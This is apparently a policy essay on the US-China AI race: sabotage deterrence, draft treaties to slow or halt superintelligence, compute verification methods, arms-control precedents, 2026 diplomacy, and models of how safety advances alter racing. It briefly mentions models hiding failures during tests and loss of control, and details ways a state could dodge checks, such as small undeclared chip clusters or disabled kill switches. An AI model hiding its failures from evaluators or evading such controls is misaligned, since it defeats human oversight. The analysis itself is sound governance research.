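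Whether an outsider should want such threats to succeed depends partly on how much safer a slowdown would be. Suppose someone thinks the United States would have a 50% chance of solving alignment in an unhindered race, and values a future shared with China at 80% of a US-led one. They accept Delaney's 60% chance that the United States would back down after an attack. If it didn't, they expect a 50% chance of nuclear war, which they value at 0, and a 50% chance that the race would continue. They should prefer sabotage to an unhindered race only if the slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment above 83%. If they put that chance of war at 10% instead, the threshold would be 67%. With these illustrative inputs, only a large gain in safety would justify even a moderate risk of nuclear war.

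### What automated research and dispersed compute would change

Barnett and Scher think a balance based on sabotage could last only while rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects. They consider both likely at present, because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Automated AI research and the spread of compute across many sites would affect each condition for deterrence differently:

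| Condition | Automated AI research | Dispersed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the forbidden act | Worse, since research agents can run on the same chips as customer services | Worse, since there are more and smaller sites to find |
| A clear line | Worse, since automation increases gradually | Worse, since a single huge data centre no longer marks a dangerous project |
| Ability to stop the act | Mixed, since research depends more on chips but its discoveries survive their loss | Much worse, since more of the project survives any attack |
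| Time to respond | Much worse if progress accelerates sharply | Worse, since a rival needs longer to disrupt enough of it |
| Certainty of a response | Higher, since rivals have more to fear | Lower, since they are less sure that an attack would work |
| Limits on escalation | Worse, since leaders have less time to try mild measures | Worse, since mild measures are more likely to fail |

Time is probably the most important of these. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, while MIRI takes seriously the possibility that it would happen too fast for rivals to respond. If a government needs four months to detect the change, convince itself and try the lower steps of the ladder, a recursion lasting a year leaves eight months for stronger measures. One lasting three months would end before the government had finished those first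 steps. Even a longer takeoff might not help much, since half of the progress in Gan's model comes in the last three months.

Spreading out and protecting a project takes money and time that its developer could have spent on research, and Delaney notes that compute is still very centralised. But once a government takes the threat of sabotage seriously, it has a strong reason to disperse and protect its projects anyway. The threat could therefore become less effective, because it drives projects into forms that are harder to see and disrupt.

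MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Barnett and Scher explain that labs would need enough protection to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not enough to keep rival states from watching and disrupting their work. Meeting both requirements would be hard, and Delaney recommends against the highest level of cybersecurity for anyone who wants MAIM to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if labs became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes alone and be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in a world of mutual sabotage as high, though they think slower development would lower the risk of loss of control to medium.

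MIRI instead proposes setting the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute that frontier AI needs. Governments could monitor these more easily than the automation of research, and would have more time to respond, but the world would also give up or postpone some useful AI. This approach would work better now than after compute has spread.

Mazarr prefers to make attacks less tempting. He proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up in AI and making their data centres and societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces a sudden defeat. If he is right, power may shift slowly enough for bargaining to work. If automated research makes the shift sudden, the leader's promise not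 to use its power would be as hard to believe as B's promise to share the other 90.

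## What an agreement between states would have to contain

An agreement to limit AI, unlike a threat of sabotage, works only if each side believes the other will keep its word even when breaking it would bring a large advantage. The parties therefore have to settle what they will limit, whom the agreement binds, how they will check one another, what happens after a breach and how the agreement ends.

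Two detailed proposals address all of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which might take decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explained the plan in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The team puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

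| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The size of training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier | Runaway automated AI research, with a pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top experts |
| Who is bound | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | The United States and China first, then all countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain |
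| How parties check | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Open research, and monitoring devices in declared data centres |
| What follows a breach | Sanctions, visa bans, export controls and, if needed, disruption of the project | Destruction of the data centres built since the deal |
| How it ends | When the risks of superintelligence are under control | With superintelligence in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved |

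### Limits on compute and research

MIRI's draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

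A low limit is harder to enforce because a cheater needs less equipment to break it. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At this rate, 290 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, using about as much electricity as a large supermarket. A run of 10²⁶ operations, closer to the size of frontier models, would take about 29,000 chips. To enforce MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to find sites a hundred times smaller than those needed for a frontier-scale run.

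Better algorithms make a limit on training compute harder to enforce every year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match today's 10²⁵ run after 27 months and today's 10²⁶ run after 53 months. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations to 10²² over those 53 months, and three H100s could complete a run of that size in 100 days.

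Automated AI research could shorten these periods. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the first tenfold gain would take about 13 months. A treaty that limited only training would let labs use existing models to search for better algorithms, so MIRI's draft restricts research as well. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its past rate, a tenfold gain would take almost nine years. But research is the hardest activity to police, because a few people can develop an idea with little equipment.

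Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research: labs would publish nearly everything about how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stayed private. Kokotajlo expects this to improve safety research and expose dangerous practices. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single lab or government had a monopoly on the strongest AI. In Gan's model, the contest for a lead is the main cause of racing, and immediate publication removes it.

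Published methods would also help criminals and anyone running a secret project. Kokotajlo replies that a secret project with smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open ones, which would have the same methods and far more compute. His argument holds only while the open projects keep advancing. During a halt, or during Plan A's pause in the 2030s, even a slow secret project could overtake everyone else, so a halt needs stricter verification than a slowdown.

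### Who has to take part

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. The two governments could therefore start an agreement on their own, but other states would have to join for it to last. These states could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and might face sanctions if they refused.

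In MIRI's draft, the United States and China run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and checks. Under Plan A, each country instead regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and every other country can verify what those companies are doing.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing US labs would also slow Chinese labs, because they depend heavily on American advances. The record of copying and distillation supports this, although a leader that paused would still lose its lead over time. One of his first steps would be a rule that labs use at most 20% of their compute for research and development and the rest to serve customers. By comparison, the racing labs in Gan's model put half of their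 compute into capability research alone.

### How states could check one another

**Locating chips.** Inspectors would start with the supply chain. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could compare factory output with sales records and with what data centre owners declare. Inspectors would then look for chips that appear in the factory's records but in nobody's declaration. New chips could also help to prove where they are by answering a coded signal. A chip that answers within five milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres from the sender, because nothing travels faster than light. This works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key to another machine. For older chips with poor records, states would need to combine intelligence, electricity data and tips from insiders.

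**Monitoring data centres.** Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites, where inspectors could count the chips and, like nuclear inspectors, install cameras and seals. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre would add 0.1% to 1% to its cost.

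The remaining 1% could still be dangerous. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1% would be 200,000 chips, which together could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 700 times MIRI's limit. Most of these chips would be scattered, and a state that collected them in one place would risk detection. But it would need only 290 of them for a banned run, few enough that it might avoid detection.

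**Checking declared workloads.** Inspectors then have to find out whether a data centre is training a new model or only running existing ones. Training on many machines usually requires them to exchange far more data than serving customers does. A device that limits data flow between groups of chips could therefore prevent large training runs while allowing ordinary use. The distinction is becoming less clear, though, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training producing answers, just as it does for customers.

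Inspectors could also rerun some of the computations that a chip owner reports. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system of this kind. The owner records what its chips computed and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the records, so that it can't change them later without being detected. Inspectors then rerun a random sample on equipment that both sides trust. If the owner falsified 1% of the records, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But this method would not detect chips the owner never declared, and inspectors would need a way to rerun the computations without seeing customers' data or being able to steal the model.

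Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are mainly for finding what a state has hidden, and they are also the main way to check compliance with limits on research. An agreement could let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice and interview researchers in private. It could also protect and reward people who report violations. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China continue to gather their own intelligence.

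| Method | What states can already do | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Trace sales and find many large users | A full register, and location checks that owners can't fake |
| Monitoring data centres | Find large sites and use ordinary cameras and seals | Agreed access, and a way to find small clusters |
| Checking workloads | Examine records if the owner cooperates | Secure devices and reruns that work at full scale |
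| Short-notice inspections | Use methods from earlier arms treaties | A legal right of entry and trained AI inspectors |
| Whistleblowers | Receive reports and offer asylum | Protection inside every participating state |
| Intelligence | Spy on foreign projects | A way to share evidence without exposing its source |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, using chip features, separate monitoring devices and people, but notes that most of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested. Kokotajlo wants companies to start work now on verification devices and on kits that restrict existing data centres to running models. Without such equipment, a president seeking a deal in 2028 could lose months waiting for engineers to build it.

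### After a breach

The parties also need to detect a breach early enough to respond, since a cheater can build up a lead while the breach goes undetected. In MIRI's draft, the response starts with ordinary pressure such as sanctions and can extend to disrupting a project. Disruption has some of the dangers of sabotage outside a treaty, but governments would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, and inspectors could supply evidence that other countries might accept.

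Plan A is meant to make cheating less rewarding. Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, each side could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The race would then go much faster than it did before the deal. To prevent this, each side would hold kill switches for its rivals' new data centres, so that if the deal ended, everyone would return to roughly the compute they had at the start.

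The switches create a new way to cheat. Suppose the United States starts with 9 units of compute and China with 1, and both grow tenfold, to 90 and 10. If every switch works, they go back to 9 and 1. If China has secretly disabled its own switches, it keeps its 10 units while the United States falls to 9. The weaker side could therefore erase a ninefold disadvantage by disabling its switches. A hacker or a false alarm could also destroy the new data centres even if everyone was keeping the agreement. Inspectors would have to check the switches at least as carefully as the chips.

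### One arms treaty that worked and one that failed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that thorough inspection can work between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 between them. Inspectors watched the destruction and could visit missile bases at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Permanent monitoring of chip factories could work similarly.

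Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. US officials later concluded that Russia had started to develop a banned missile by the mid-2000s. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. This history is a good reason to make the checks in an AI agreement last as long as the limits they support, though the timing doesn't prove that inspections had prevented cheating while they lasted.

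The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had helped negotiate the convention, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made some real medical products.

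In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

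AI has features of both cases. Large stocks of chips are somewhat like missiles, since they come from a few factories and inspectors can count them. AI research is more like biology, because the same people and equipment can do permitted and forbidden work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet well over a decade passed before a senior insider exposed it. An agreement with an authoritarian state therefore shouldn't depend heavily on whistleblowers.

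Kokotajlo prefers two other comparisons. The first is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which he sees a leading power restraining itself to get a deal, although nuclear weapons are much less likely than AI to turn on their owners. The second is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their officials coordinated constantly even as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together on AI in the same way. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking, and they became rivals again soon after defeating it. Washington and Beijing would need to see uncontrolled AI as a comparable threat.

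### Objections to a deal

Critics such as Hunter Ash think an agreement would be nearly impossible to enforce. Scher and colleagues reply that their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they admit that there is no political will for it and that technical progress could make it less effective. Their reply is convincing for the largest training runs, which need thousands of expensive chips, but much less so for research on algorithms and for runs just above 10²⁴ operations. As the earlier games showed, verification doesn't have to be perfect to make restraint the better choice, but a missed violation would do more harm under a halt than under a slowdown.

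Delay also makes the objection stronger, because every year more chips spread around the world and a secret project needs fewer of them. Scher and colleagues therefore want negotiators to have measures ready before leaders decide to act, and they describe a staged version that builds on current policies.

Another objection is that a deal would protect those who are already ahead. Under MIRI's limits, American and Chinese companies could go on selling models that nobody else could lawfully match, while their governments controlled the council that sets the rules. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, since it recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to renounce nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can respond faster and reflects who has power over AI today. They also admit that their proposal would give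 up the US lead, so it wouldn't simply benefit the leaders.

Plan A deals with this objection better, since publication lets others catch up. But that also makes it hard to win support from the leading labs and from a US government that wants to stay ahead. MIRI's draft has the opposite political problem, because states that are behind would have to accept staying behind, at least in building models.

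Critics also worry that enforcing an agreement would concentrate power. Governments would know where every large collection of chips was and what it was being used for, and a ruler could use that knowledge against companies or political opponents. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal creates some ways for authoritarian rule to arise, but they think continuing on the current course creates more. Kokotajlo, like Katzke and Futerman, warns that superintelligence could end American democracy, and he sees this risk as a reason to want a deal.

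These replies are strongest for people who expect superintelligence soon. If it is decades away, a monitoring system would do political harm long before it prevented anything. Plan A has no global regulator, which removes one possible centre of power, but each government would still gain more control over its own labs. Court-enforceable limits on what inspectors may collect would help in a democracy but would offer little protection in China.

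### What states have agreed so far

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent kept chip export controls out of the talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade negotiations.

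Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, hold the next exchange in November and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though this wasn't specifically about AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list calls it AI.

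An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count. By mid-November it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The channel depends on governments reporting their own failures, and they may lie, as the Soviet government did when it blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

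Chinese negotiators wanted to settle some of these details in November. The two sides would discuss common definitions of serious risks, work out rules for reporting incidents and bring more countries into the conversation, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account that had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations. The reporting rules would cover how quickly to report, what to share and the consequences of failing to report. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

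It's unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account nor China's mentions a session of the dialogue, agreed reporting rules or a working channel. Five days later, Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the exchange as scheduled for November. He called the incident channel a good first step but said it helps only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

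The main result claimed for the Shenzhen meeting is an agreement on military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention an understanding about military decisions.

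If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than the one between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has published a text that defines a "major" action or how much a person must do to be involved, so an officer who approves a machine's targets every few seconds might count. Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

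Other countries have tried to involve more governments and companies. On 9 November six states, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight.

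None of these steps limits the size of training runs, the number of chips, automated research or the speed of development. None gives inspectors access to a foreign lab or sets a penalty for a breach. They could still lead to something stronger, since a treaty would also need officials to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

China has not said whether it would accept a limit. On 8 December a reporter asked its foreign ministry about Amodei's view that everyone should act if a global, verifiable pause including China were possible. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China supports discussing AI safety at the United Nations and in other multilateral forums, and wants a broadly agreed global framework, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. He and China's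 leader expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

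## How progress in alignment changes the race

States have not yet agreed on any limit to the speed of AI development, so alignment researchers have to work while the race goes on. A safety advance can change the race in three ways. It can lower the risk at a given speed of development, lower the safety tax (the speed or performance a developer gives up for safety), or change how fast rivals choose to go.

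Rivals may respond to better safety by taking more risks, which is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online version of a race model, gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples. In such cases, riskier behaviour usually cancels only part of the benefit. It could cancel more in a race, because a lab can get ahead by taking the extra risk that better safety allows.

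### How a breakthrough can backfire

In the 2013 model, when two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, with e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Now suppose a breakthrough removes a fraction *a* of the danger from skipping precautions.

Cutting corners still raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but it adds less danger. So the teams cut more corners, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from µ/(en) to (1 − a)µ/(en). This continues until they have no precautions left to drop, after which the risk is 1 − a.

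| Danger removed (a) | Risk if teams don't respond | Safety level they now choose | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 20% |

Total risk falls only if a is greater than the teams' original safety level, which is one half here, so the more careful the teams were, the bigger the breakthrough has to be.

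A breakthrough can instead lower the safety tax, the score a team gives up by taking precautions. If full precautions lower a team's score by half a point instead of one, the effect is the same as doubling µ. The risk falls from 50% to zero when no team knows any capability, from 67% to 33% when each knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% when all capabilities are public. In this model, a lower safety tax never raises the risk. The effect of an advance therefore depends on whether it lowers the tax or makes careless development safer, though many real methods probably do some of both.

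Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. The example above also depends on such simplifications. A more robust conclusion is that rivals' responses will offset part of the benefit. They will offset less of it if labs are already going about as fast as they can, because those labs can't speed up much.

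### When rivals can wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar reversal in a race that lasts many periods. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in three steps. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and perhaps learn more. A state that reaches the third step can deploy safely and be sure of success. Winning is worth 0 to a state, a rival's victory −e, and a disaster −1.

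In one of their examples, each attempt to deploy the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose both states have reached the second step, e is 0.3, and the powerful version's chance of disaster is 25%. The model implies that both can settle for the weaker version, and that the race then ends in disaster about 9% of the time.

If safety research cuts the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 15%, both states deploy it instead of the weaker version, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Research would have to cut the risk of the powerful version to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at the start.

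The same research helps if the rivals are more hostile. With enmity (e) at 0.6, both states already deploy the powerful version when its risk is 25%, so cutting that risk to 15% lowers the overall risk from about 26% to 16%. Lower enmity is still better, but the research reduces caution less among hostile rivals because they are already less cautious.

When several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues look only at the safest one, so real rivals could do worse. They also assume just three levels of knowledge, which probably makes changes in behaviour more abrupt than in reality. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had not fielded for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety could persuade a government to deploy them while substantial risks remained.

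Most labs are not holding back in this way, so there is reason to expect safety advances to help. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was an exception. An advance that ended such a pause early could increase risk if other dangers remained.

### Compute prices and the safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, represent the safety tax by a number, θ. In their model, labs buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a lab spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety, its performance p and its odds s of not causing a disaster are

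p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

A 1% increase in performance therefore lowers the odds of safety by about θ%, unless the lab spends more on safety. The tax can even be negative. For example, few people would buy an unsafe self-driving car, so its maker may have to improve safety to sell it.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lab quadruples its spending on both performance and safety. Its performance doubles, and its odds of safety change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). If its risk of disaster was 10% (9 to 1 odds of safety), the risk falls to about 7% if θ is 0.5 but rises to about 14% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when labs are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If alignment research lowered θ below this threshold, cheaper compute would make the labs safer instead of more dangerous.

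Subsidies can backfire because a lab can spend subsidised compute on performance as well as safety. In the model, a very large subsidy to one lab makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. If one lab is more productive than its rival and the safety tax is fairly high, subsidising the more productive lab works best, but if the tax is very high, it is better to subsidise neither.

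Helping the lab that worries more about disaster isn't always right either. Its rival may respond by taking less care over safety, and the careful lab may be unable to make up for the added danger. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the game numerically for many sets of inputs, and did not prove that they hold in general.

The safety tax also depends on the customer. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, expects government and business customers to be more cautious than consumers, which gives labs a commercial reason to make products for these customers safer. Labs don't face this pressure on models they use only for their own research.

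### A higher threshold or a lower hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a faster-rising safety threshold favours pacing, while a lower hazard above the threshold favours racing.

In the earlier example, the threshold rises at half of full speed and firms pace only if the hazard is at least 0.5, so they race when it is 0.4. If alignment research made the threshold rise at 0.7 of full speed, the minimum hazard for pacing would fall to 0.3. The same firms could then pace, because they would give up less by staying safe.

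Suppose the threshold still rises at half of full speed, the hazard is 0.7 and the firms are pacing. If researchers cut the hazard to 0.4 without making the threshold rise faster, pacing would no longer be an equilibrium, and the firms would start racing and go from no danger to a hazard of 0.4. If they had already been racing, the same research would have made them safer.

Learning how to align stronger systems would probably raise the threshold, while better ways to contain a misaligned system would mostly lower the hazard above it. Containment research is still worthwhile, especially if labs are already above the threshold, but it does less to help them slow down together. Faster alignment research doesn't guarantee restraint, because if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually above the threshold, a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms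 can develop AI.

### Sharing safety methods

Publishing a safety method makes it available to weaker labs, which often have the most reason to skimp on safety. It may also prevent one side from seeing itself as the only responsible developer. Tan's preliminary analysis suggests that differences in safety investment could lead a state to deploy early because it believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Sharing the method would reduce those differences.

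The main danger is that a published safety method could also make a rival's AI more powerful. Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile laggard with a real chance of winning may become more careful if it catches up, because it no longer has to take big risks to compete. A moderately hostile or very weak laggard may stay out of the race until it catches up, so helping it catch up can increase the risk.

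They suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share a method until it greatly reduces the danger, or work on a weaker version of a technology that states might choose over the stronger one. But if rivals are already deploying dangerous systems, waiting withholds a method that could make those systems safer.

A leader could also ask for something in return for what it shares. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The leader has a reason to offer this deal if the two aren't too close in capability. The best alignment methods to share would be those that reveal little about how to train a stronger model.

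Rivals will also be more willing to adopt a method if it barely slows them down. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P Doom* argues that cautious labs will adopt safety methods that slow them down while reckless labs ignore them, which could give reckless labs the lead. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats how much usefulness an AI loses under a safety measure as an important predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one.

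The 20% extra compute that OpenAI's new monitoring needed gives a rough idea of how much such methods could slow a lab. Suppose a lab needed that much extra compute for all its research, and its progress depended on the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. Its research would be about 9% slower, and it would lose roughly one month a year. A country that is four to nine months ahead could sustain this for several years. A lab that is one month ahead of its nearest domestic rival could lose its lead within a year, unless the rival adopted the same method. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more broadly that safety policy wouldn't make the country lose its lead.

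### Evidence that rivals believe

Evidence of danger should make rivals more cautious, but they can also learn from it that another lab is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but rivals can infer from it that the lab has probably made progress.

In one example, a rival initially sees a 22% chance that the lab has reached an important milestone. A public warning raises this to 60%, and the rival speeds up 61% of the time. The warning lets defenders lower the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, but the rival adds 4 points if it speeds up. On balance, the warning reduces the risk as long as the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time.

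With a confidential channel to defenders, the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls to about 8%, and the total reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. Larger rewards for public warnings can make matters worse, because they lead to more warnings and make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. The lab gains from a warning only by preventing an accident that would hurt it too, so it won't publish one that does more harm than good.

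A possible real case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to its cyber tools, but Ding notes that public records don't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release plans. The evidence that labs respond to signs of progress is clearer. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

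Researchers can reduce this side effect by showing the danger in models that are already public, or by letting an outside evaluator report it without naming the lab. Rivals would then learn about the hazard without learning much about who is ahead. Older models are weaker evidence, though, because their failures may look harmless or may not carry over to stronger models.

When rivals disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, a test that both sides accept could persuade the less worried side to slow down. The US and Chinese governments have discussed exchanging methods for testing models. But a test could also convince the more worried side that racing is safe, which would be a disaster if the test were wrong.

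The two sides should agree in advance on what would count as failure, and try the test on systems with known, deliberately hidden flaws. Reporting only whether a model passed would reveal less about its strength than publishing its scores.

### Whether safety work mainly speeds up deployment

Some critics think that solving obvious safety problems can do more harm than good. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving these "legible" problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for problems that leaders don't understand or notice. On this view, making a hidden problem visible to leaders would be almost as good as solving it.

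Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem, and leaders will deploy as soon as a visible one is solved. If the visible problem takes five years to solve, researchers have about a 41% chance of solving the hidden one first. If it takes three years, the chance falls to 27%. But if leaders would deploy after three years anyway, solving the visible problem by then is an improvement.

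The argument therefore depends on whether leaders wait, and some evidence suggests they do. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed visible problems, and Anthropic's policy still ties some delays to whether its safeguards are adequate. But Hegseth has put speed ahead of perfect alignment, and no team in the role-playing games took the last chance to wait.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best historical example of safety work that sped up deployment. Researchers developed it partly to align AI with what people want, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT more helpful. It made language models easier to sell as well as better behaved. The research still may not have done more harm than good, because labs might have found another way to make chatbots useful, perhaps with less attention to safety.

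### What researchers can measure

Even a rough estimate of how much labs speed up in response to a safety method would help show whether the method reduces risk overall. Suppose a method removes 20% of the risk at a given speed. If risk is proportional to speed, labs would have to go 25% faster to cancel the benefit. If risk grows with the square of speed, going about 12% faster would cancel it.

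| Quantity | What researchers can measure now | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | Extra compute, delay and lost performance from a method | The cost of aligning much stronger systems |
| Risk at a given speed | How often a model fails tests with and without the method | The risk of rare catastrophes, and of failures that models hide during tests |
| Returns to safety spending | How safety scores improve with compute | Whether those scores track real alignment |
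| Speed of safety progress | How quickly methods improve on fixed tests | How fast the true safety threshold rises |
| Rivals' response | Changes in release dates and disclosed compute use | What rivals would have done without the advance |
| Enmity and willingness to wait | Stated preferences and past pauses | What leaders would do when victory seemed close |

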